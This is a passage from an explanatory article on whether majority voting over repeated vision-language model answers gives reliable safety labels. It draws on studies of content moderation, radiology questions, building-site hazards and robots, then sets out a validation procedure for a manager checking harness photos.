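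The checkers changed 15.6% of the majority labels overall, ranging from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the checkers saw the models' labels while checking, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. The eight people also scored 600 items without seeing any model labels. Comparing those scores with the models' majority labels could have revealed such a bias, but Zhao and colleagues report only how well the people agreed with one another.

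The study also shows that a larger vote can add little. The table gives the weighted kappa with the final labels for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The last column gives the results when the model answered in 14 different roles, such as judge, doctor and journalist.

| Model | One run | Vote over 14 runs | Vote over 14 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
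| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Giving the model different roles worked better than repeating the question, but for the two larger models, a single run scored higher than either vote. The differences are small and may be due to chance. These results give no reason to expect 14 answers to be closer to human judgement than one.

### Content moderation

Disagreement can still help decide which labels a person should check. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *RuleSafe-VL* to build a test of content moderation. They drew on the public rules of platforms such as YouTube and Reddit and collected cases of nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury, each with an image and text. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice. If the four answers split 3–1 or 2–2, the case went to experts, who had to justify the final label from the rules and the evidence.

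The experts reviewed 1,161 disputed cases. They confirmed the existing label in 651, changed or settled it in 440, and removed 86 because no label was defensible. (These outcomes add up to 1,177, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) The experts kept the label in only a little more than half of the disputed cases, so disagreement was a good reason to consult them.

When all four answers matched, the label stood unless an audit caught a problem. The final test has 2,166 cases. Adding the removed cases and subtracting the disputed ones leaves roughly 1,100 unanimous cases, about half of the test. Lu and colleagues had a random 300 of these audited for errors that the models shared, but they do not report the result. Without that result, readers cannot tell how reliable these labels were before the audit, or how many errors remain in the unaudited cases. The four answers also come from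 only two models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Many of the cases have no right answer without more context. For example, a graphic image may be acceptable in medical teaching but not in entertainment. Lu and colleagues tested whether models recognise when that context is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only 4% to 13% of these cases, depending on the topic, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 33% to 54%. In the rest, the models treated the evidence as sufficient for a decision. Including the rules in a structured form helped most models slightly but made GPT-5.4 worse.

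The same problem arises on the building site when a worker's body hides the harness clip. If the only labels are "clipped" and "unclipped", the model has to guess in all five samples, and it may guess "clipped" every time. The labels should therefore include "cannot tell", and the manager should test whether the model uses it.

### Clinical questions

The most direct test of whether voting prevents dangerous errors used written questions without images. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

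For eight of the models, the researchers compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote. For the vote, six models answered each question 20 times, DeepSeek-V3.2 5 times and DeepSeek-R1 3 times. The table shows averages over the eight models, as percentages of all questions.

| Information given with the question | Accuracy: one answer → vote | High-risk errors: one answer → vote | Dangerous overconfidence after the vote |
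|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 → 80.0 | 9.4 → 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Retrieved reference text | 80.8 → 81.2 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Clinician's notes plus a distracting sentence | 94.5 → 94.6 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 2.2 |

Without extra information, voting reduced high-risk errors by only 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question out of 200 per model.

The last column counts high-risk errors made with a confidence of at least 0.8. Confidence here depends on how widely a model's samples spread over the options, and it equals 1 if all samples give the same option. These confident errors make up 70% to 79% of the high-risk errors after the vote. If a hospital had accepted every answer with a confidence of 0.8 or more and sent the rest to a doctor, the doctor would have seen only about a quarter of the high-risk errors.

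Better information helped far more than extra samples. Across all 34 models in the main experiment, a clinician's notes reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinician knew the right answers when writing the notes, so a real system is unlikely to match that reduction. In tests of realistic retrieval, a more elaborate search system had higher accuracy than a simple one (78.1% compared with 76.0%) but also more dangerous overconfidence (8.0% compared with 5.7%). A team that looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the more dangerous system.

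Wind and colleagues also tested votes among three different models, including a panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. When all three received the same retrieved text, the panel's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.0%, but the share of questions on which all three chose the same wrong option also rose, from 7.0% to 9.0%. More than two thirds of the panel's remaining errors were then unanimous. A shared reference text can therefore lead different models to the same mistake.

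The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. Without extra information, 53% to 97% of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Human checks on the kinds of question that cause these errors could therefore prevent much of the harm, but people first need known answers to identify those questions.

### Hazards on building sites

A different kind of error dominates in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), which tested whether VLMs can tell when a worker is close enough for an excavator to strike. Zhou edited 355 building-site scenes so that the same worker stood either near the machine or well away from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Both models ran at temperature zero, so the study does not test repeated sampling.

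The worker's distance from the machine made little difference to the models' answers. Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 85% of the scenes with the worker near the machine and 76% of those with the worker far away. In the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest away, it still raised a false alarm 66% of the time. InternVL answered "HAZARD" for every scene.

When Zhou then removed the worker from the scenes, Qwen's rate of "HAZARD" answers fell to 11%. Qwen was apparently reacting to a worker and an excavator being in the same picture, and much less to the distance between them. InternVL still answered "HAZARD" for every scene without a worker, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce that answer.

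The false alarms also occurred on real photographs. Among 140 unedited images, each showing a worker and an excavator, Qwen found 65 of 70 violations but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes. Its scores ranked violations above safe scenes with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A test set in which the safe photographs showed no workers would have hidden this weakness.

By a rough estimate from Zhou's figures, voting would make Qwen's false alarms more frequent and leave InternVL's almost unchanged. For an image with exactly Qwen's average score for a distant worker, a single sample at a temperature of 1 would wrongly answer "HAZARD" 66% of the time, and a majority of five would do so 79% of the time. InternVL's average score is so high that it would answer "SAFE" only about once in 3,000 samples.

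The models contained better information than their answers showed. A simple classifier using their internal activations could tell near from far with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. When Zhou used this signal to correct Qwen's answers, the share of distant workers correctly labelled safe rose from 36% to 58% in that test, with no loss of detected hazards. But the classifier was trained on edited scenes, and for Qwen it did no better than guessing on the real photographs (AUROC 0.52), so it isn't yet a solution for a real site.

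### Danger around robots

In a study of mobile robots, VLMs almost never recognised the most dangerous situations. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 34,912 camera frames from 25 recordings. The models labelled the situation in each frame "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". The researchers measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the three labels rather than from repeated samples.

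The best accuracy was 73.4%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored about 71.6%, because that share of the frames was safe. No combination of model, input and number of frames identified more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe frames, or about 15. If a model had a 1.06% chance of recognising each unsafe frame, five independent samples would give at least one correct warning for only about 5% of them.

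Differing definitions may explain part of this failure. The researchers set the correct labels by distance, with "unsafe" starting at 0.35 to 0.6 metres depending on the recording, but they did not give the models these limits. The prompt described an unsafe state as contact, collision, extreme closeness or an unavoidable crash. A model that called a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe" might have understood the scene but used a different limit. Farooq and colleagues also count a "potentially unsafe" answer as an early warning, because it describes a scene that may soon become unsafe. InternVL was better at early warning in several set-ups, although Qwen2.5-VL was the best classifier overall. But a team that needs the "unsafe" label itself could not use any of the models as tested.

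The models' confidence was not a reliable filter either. Qwen2.5-VL was usually more confident when it was right. But given long sequences of camera frames and no other sensor data, InternVL was more confident when it was wrong (the correlation between confidence and correctness was about −0.5), so accepting its most confident answers would have favored errors.

### Repeated passes over damaged images

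In *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2025) labelled a test cheaply by running a small VLM several times on each input. The test, DIQ-H, measures how VLMs cope with blurred, noisy and heavily compressed video, which is common on moving robots and vehicles. To vary the small VLM's outputs, the researchers added noise and blur to the image and randomly switched off parts of the network, rather than relying on temperature.

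They measured the disagreement between two passes by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their output probabilities p and q:

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. D is 0 if the two passes give identical probabilities and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If one pass gives "clipped" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, D is 0.10. The software averages D over all pairs of passes, keeps the label if the average is below a threshold, and otherwise runs the model again.

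Measured against human-verified labels, accuracy rose from 72.2% before refinement to 83.3% after it. Repeated passes may help to clean up labels, but one label in six was still wrong. Repetition may not explain the whole gain, because the unrefined labels came from "GPT-4o-lightweight" and the refined ones from "GPT-4o-strict". Wan and colleagues do not say how many labels they checked. An error that appears in every pass has a divergence near 0, so the divergence filter keeps it, as a vote would.

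### The cost of voting on rare hazards

Majority voting has a further problem when hazards are rare and hard to see. Suppose the manager has 1,000 photographs, of which 50 show a hazard. In each sample, the model detects a hazard with a probability of 0.4 and raises a false alarm on a safe photograph with a probability of 0.05. Assume for now that the five samples for each photograph are independent. The binomial formula behind the vote then gives these results:

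| The software reports a hazard if | Hazards found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| A single sample does | 20 | 48 | 92.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 samples do | 16 | 1 | 96.5% |
| At least 2 of 5 samples do | 33 | 21 | 96.2% |
| At least 1 of 5 samples does | 46 | 215 | 78.1% |

The majority vote has the highest accuracy but is a poor choice for safety, because it misses 34 of the 50 hazards, more than a single sample does. Its accuracy is high because it removes nearly all the false alarms, and there are 19 times as many safe photographs as dangerous ones.

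A two-vote rule finds 13 more hazards than a single sample and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. The extra samples help here only because the rule no longer requires a majority.

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. If k of n samples report a hazard, the odds that there really is one are

odds = (π / (1 − π)) × (d / f)ᵏ × ((1 − d) / (1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

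where π is the share of photographs with a hazard, d is the detection rate per sample and f is the false-alarm rate per sample. With the numbers above, one vote out of five gives odds of about 1 to 15, and two votes give odds of 0.85 to 1. The manager should therefore act on two votes if missing a hazard is at least 1.2 times as costly as a false alarm, and on a single vote if it is at least 15 times as costly. If a false alarm means that someone looks at a photograph for ten seconds, and a missed hazard could mean a fatal fall, a single vote is clearly enough.

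If a single vote were enough to send a photograph to a person, that person would review 261 photographs and find 46 hazards. That is about six photographs per hazard, compared with 20 if the person looked at all 1,000. The other 739 photographs would contain about four hazards that no sample had reported.

These figures are optimistic, because samples of the same photograph tend to repeat the same errors. Suppose half of the hazards are easy, with a detection rate of 0.7 per sample, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. The average is still 0.4, and one sample still finds 20 hazards, but acting on a single vote out of five now finds 35 instead of 46. In the extreme case, the model always sees 20 of the hazards and never sees the other 30, so every rule finds 20, however many samples the manager pays for. Similarly, if the same 48 safe photographs trigger a false alarm in every sample, the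 majority vote keeps all 48 false alarms.

To tell which of these situations applies, the manager needs photographs with known hazards and a count of how many of those hazards appear in none, some or all of the samples. The average detection rate does not distinguish between the situations.

### The minimum validation

A team that plans to rely on sampled labels for safety needs, at a minimum, images labelled by qualified people, error rates for each label, an audit of cases where all the samples agree, and a test of the model without the image.

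The labelled images should come from the same cameras, sites and conditions as the images the model will process. The labellers should not see the model's answers, since seeing such answers may have influenced the checkers in the MAVEN study. At least two people should label part of the set independently, and the team should calculate kappa from their labels. If two inspectors often disagree about whether a harness is safe, the team needs a clearer definition before it can measure anyone's errors, including the model's.

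The number of hazards in the set matters more than the number of images. If 5% of photographs show a hazard, 400 random photographs contain about 20. If the model finds 8 of them, its measured detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%. With 100 hazards and the same detection rate, the interval narrows to between 31% and 50%. Finding 100 hazards takes about 2,000 random photographs, so many teams will prefer to collect hazards deliberately. They should include difficult ones, because people tend to remember and collect the obvious cases.

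A set with extra hazards makes alarms look more trustworthy than they will be in normal use. The team can correct for this by measuring the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F of the whole voting rule, and then calculating what share of the alarms will be real:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π must be the share of photographs that show a hazard in normal use. For the rule that acts on one vote out of five, D is 0.92 and F is 0.23. If 5% of photographs show a hazard, 18% of the alarms are real. If only 1% do, 4% of the alarms are real.

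The team should count errors separately for each label, because a model can be accurate on one and useless on another. In the content moderation test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 99.9% of the prohibited cases but only 5.2% of the permitted ones, because it prohibited nearly everything. The robot study had the opposite problem, with reasonable overall accuracy but almost no correct "unsafe" labels. The team should also choose its voting rule on one part of the labelled set and measure errors on another, because a rule chosen and tested on the same images tends to suit those images in particular.

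The audit should cover images on which every sample gave the reassuring answer, since nobody would otherwise look at them. The auditor draws these images at random and labels them without knowing what the model answered. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n images is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. An audit of 300 images that finds no errors therefore supports the claim that fewer than 1% of these unanimous labels are wrong, with 95% confidence.

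Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. In the example with independent samples, about 0.5% of the unanimously safe photographs show a hazard. An audit of 300 of these photographs would find no hazards about one time in five. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would include about 500 with a hazard that no one had noticed.

The test without the image shows whether the model could have given the same answers without it. The team asks the same questions with the photograph missing or swapped for another, as in the work on "stable wrongness", and compares the labels and, if available, their probabilities. A more demanding version changes only the detail that matters, as Zhou did when he moved and removed the worker. For harnesses, the manager could photograph a worker in the same place on the ground, first with the clip attached and then with it unattached. If the label is "in place" for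 both photographs, the model isn't basing it on the clip.

These results apply to one model, one prompt and one voting rule. A new model version or camera angle can change the errors, so the team should keep the labelled set and repeat the test after each change. The team should also add to the set any hazards that the model missed and people found on site, because random samples contain few of them.

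If the audit finds unclipped harnesses among the unanimous "in place" labels, the manager can't use those labels to decide which workers to leave uninspected. The manager can still use the "missing" votes to help decide which photographs an inspector looks at first.
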